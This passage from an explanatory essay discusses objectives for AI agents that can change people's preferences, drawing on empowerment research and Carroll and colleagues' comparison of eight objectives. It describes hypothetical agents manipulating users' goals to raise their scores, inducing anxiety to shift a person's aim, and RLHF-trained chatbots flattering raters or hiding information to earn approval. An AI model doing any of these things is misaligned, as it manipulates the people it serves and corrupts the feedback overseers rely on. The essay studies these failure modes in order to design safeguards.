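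The researchers prove a link between empowerment and reward. If people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the agent looks far enough ahead, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all those goals and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees some benefit on average across every goal a person might have. It doesn't guarantee any benefit to an operator who wants only tray A.

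A simulated cook and the empowering assistant together scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 points in three video-game kitchens. With an assistant that acted at random, the pair scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. With one that tried to infer the cook's reward, they scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, which was much worse than random in the third kitchen. In another kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The researchers didn't test the method with real people.

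*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, whose suggestions often start out helpful but then implement the wrong functions. Its method, Empower, needs no human feedback. With a small Llama model, it more than doubled the rate at which programs were correct on the first attempt, compared with the strongest alternative. That rate measures what gets done with the assistant, so it doesn't show whether programmers learned anything.

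The same is true of empowerment in general. The formula measures the person's control while the agent is helping, so an arm that corrects every bad push raises the measured control without teaching the operator anything. A designer who wants to teach should measure control with the agent switched off.

Settled goals are another difficulty. The formula uses what people actually do, so someone who always pushes toward tray A has zero empowerment however well the arm responds, because pushes that never vary carry no information. Over months of working together, an agent could raise its score by making such a person less sure of what they want.

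The Berkeley and Princeton researchers give a similar warning about commitments. Having a child limits a family's choice of holidays, but people don't want an assistant that discourages them from having children. Kanwal and Tran would use empowerment mainly when the system is unsure what the person wants, which avoids much of this problem. Once an operator has said that a colleague is waiting at tray A, keeping tray C equally easy to reach no longer helps the operator much.

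### Eight ways to score a person who changes

None of these methods specifies whose preferences should count when a person does change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ on this point. The table applies these objectives to the ten-round tray example, where the designer can leave the operator alone, teach them or shift their goal.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the outcome | Best choice in ten rounds | How it can fail |
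|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Shift (7.7, against 7.0 for teaching) | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those they end up with | Shift (7.2 against 7.0) | The agent can manufacture approval |
| Initial | Those they start with | Teach (7.0 against 0.5) | It can keep people as they are |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had at each moment without the agent | Teach, if they would have kept wanting tray A | The agent gets no credit for helping them improve on that course |
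| Constrained real-time | Theirs at each moment, but only plans that leave the course of their preferences unchanged are allowed | Teach, unless learning about the lag counts as a change | It may allow almost nothing |
| Myopic | Their current ones, for the next step only | No difference (0.5 each) | It misses slow harms and slow lessons |
| Privileged | Those the designers consider correct | Depends on the tray the designers pick | The designers may be wrong |
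| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every version of the person that could come about | Teach | It may allow only inaction |

Several of these objectives correspond to methods already described. Tian and colleagues used a privileged objective when they marked one tray as correct. Path-specific training and the penalized recommender from 2022 are both close to the natural-shifts objective. The recommender also scored users' consumption by the preferences they would otherwise have had.

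Scoring by initial preferences works well in the tray example, but it can also reward a robot for keeping people's preferences from changing. In the cooking game where doing a job makes a person like it more, a player who initially cares only about delivering plates might wander into a far corner of the kitchen. They could carry an onion on the way back with almost no extra effort, which would raise the team's score. But they would then start to enjoy delivering onions and would deliver fewer plates. A robot that scores by their initial preferences would gain by blocking them from picking up the onion.

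Asking the player again next month might not help. If the robot has kept them away from onions all that time, they will probably still say they prefer plates.

Scoring an agent by someone's initial preferences can even give it a reason to change what that person wants. In another of the paper's examples, admittedly a far-fetched one, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The agent makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but is less happy than before.

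Scoring by final preferences is reasonable in that people often judge better in hindsight, but the agent can influence those preferences. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories becomes worthwhile for the agent after one step under final scoring, rather than only from the third step under real-time scoring, because final scoring ignores Bob's original objection.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn approval by flattering the rater or hiding information from them.

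### When every version of the person has to do at least as well

To avoid choosing between the earlier and later person, Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that version $\theta$ of the person would give, on average, to what happens under the policy $\pi$. The policy passes if every version that could come about scores it at least as highly as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent does nothing:

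$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

The tray example has two versions of the operator, one who wants tray A and one who wants tray C. Each scores all ten rounds by their own goal, including rounds when the operator was aiming for the other tray.

| What the agent does | Score by the version who wants A | Score by the version who wants C | Does it pass? |
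|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the operator alone | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Teaches the operator about the lag | 7.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shifts the operator's goal to tray C | 0.5 | 7.2 | No, because 0.5 is less than 5 |

A second condition rejects any policy that passes the first if another passing policy is better for one version and no worse for the rest. Teaching is better than leaving the operator alone by the tray A standard and equally good by the tray C standard, so it is the only one of the three options that meets both conditions.

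Because the criterion compares expected scores, it can allow a policy that sometimes shifts the goal. If the agent chooses at random, teaching 70% of the time and shifting the goal 30% of the time, its expected score is 5.05 by tray A's standard and 2.16 by tray C's. This policy passes, and always teaching doesn't rule it out because always teaching scores lower by tray C's standard. Carroll and colleagues leave open how best to choose among the remaining policies. A designer could pick the one that scores highest by the goals people started with, which here is teaching every time.

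In other cases the criterion is too strict. The version who wants tray C did not mind objects landing in tray A. If they lost a tenth of a point for each one, their score would be −0.5 with no agent and −0.7 with teaching, so teaching would fail. Any single version can rule out a policy, and more versions can do so when an agent has more ways to change someone.

The criterion would also block many welcome changes. In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Because her preferences before and after exercising conflict, the criterion only permits the trainer to do nothing. A music teacher would face the same problem with a student who resents the hours spent on Bach but would later be glad of them.

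The criterion doesn't always favour inaction, though. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor would rather have either career than stay stuck. The criterion then allows an AI system to talk Taylor into one of them. Inaction always meets the first condition, but here it fails the second, so Kanwal and Tran are wrong to write that inaction is always acceptable under this criterion.

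Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. They conclude this even while assuming that designers know exactly what every version of a person wants and how people change, so better data alone wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. If a system has no action that every version of a person would accept, they suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

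In their 2026 reply, Kanwal and Tran agree that the mathematics of preference change doesn't settle which changes are acceptable. They propose that the system improve people's estimated well-being within several limits. These include the influence budget, the rule about factual error, the person's approval at the end, and a cap on conflict among the person's wants and values.

Combining limits helps. Approval at the end is easy to manufacture, but it becomes much harder if the agent can change someone only slightly and can't make their beliefs less accurate. The limit on inner conflict is more doubtful, since Alice's assistant could meet it by soothing away her worries about her health. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and haven't tested it. Someone would also still have to choose the baseline and set every limit.

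### A coach, a collaborator and a recommender

Since no objective suits every agent, designers should start from what the person has asked for.

| Agent | What to reward | What should earn nothing | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coach | Unaided performance at the task the learner chose | Getting the learner to choose an easier task | Compare the learner's goals before and after |
| A collaborator on a shared task | Progress toward the goal the person named | Any change in that goal | Pause if goals move further than an agreed limit |
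| A recommender whose users want wider tastes | Variety in what users sample, and how well they can then predict what they will enjoy | Extra engagement that comes from a new taste | A limit that each user sets and renews |

An objective is easiest to choose for a coach, because a coach can do its job without a model of what the learner wants. The designers can fix the task in advance and reward how well the learner would do alone. When a lesson is about something measurable, such as the lag, they can reward accuracy directly. They should still check that lessons don't make one goal more tiresome than another, and that the score doesn't penalize a driver who can reverse into a parking space but prefers not to. A learner who wants to change tasks should be able to do so without the coach's involvement.

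A collaborator needs to know the goal to be useful. A path-specific objective suits it best, one that treats the goal as delicate but lets the agent improve the person's knowledge. If an operator names tray A on Monday, the agent plans the whole week as though they will keep wanting tray A, which gives it a reason to teach them about the lag. If they name tray C on Thursday, it helps with tray C from then on but earns nothing for causing the switch. Before anyone has named a tray, the agent can keep both within reach. Because the agent may still shift goals by accident, the designers should regularly compare its operators with people who work alone.

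The recommender's users have asked for their preferences to change, so an objective that prevented all change would deny them the service. Unambiguous desirability probably would too, since someone who loves only jazz may give an evening of folk music a low score, even if they would later come to love it. But these users haven't asked to acquire whichever taste keeps them on the app longest.

The app can let users choose the method, such as one unfamiliar album a week with an explanation of why people like it. Users can pick the genres, or the app can pick them at random, but it shouldn't choose them by predicted engagement. To reward learning, the app can ask users to predict how much they will enjoy the next folk album, without showing them its own prediction, and then compare their answer with the rating they give afterwards.

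Each user also needs a larger influence budget than usual, which they set themselves. Every few months, they could go two weeks without recommendations and then decide whether to continue. The app should count how many kinds of music each person now chooses, because someone who has swapped jazz for folk hasn't widened their tastes.
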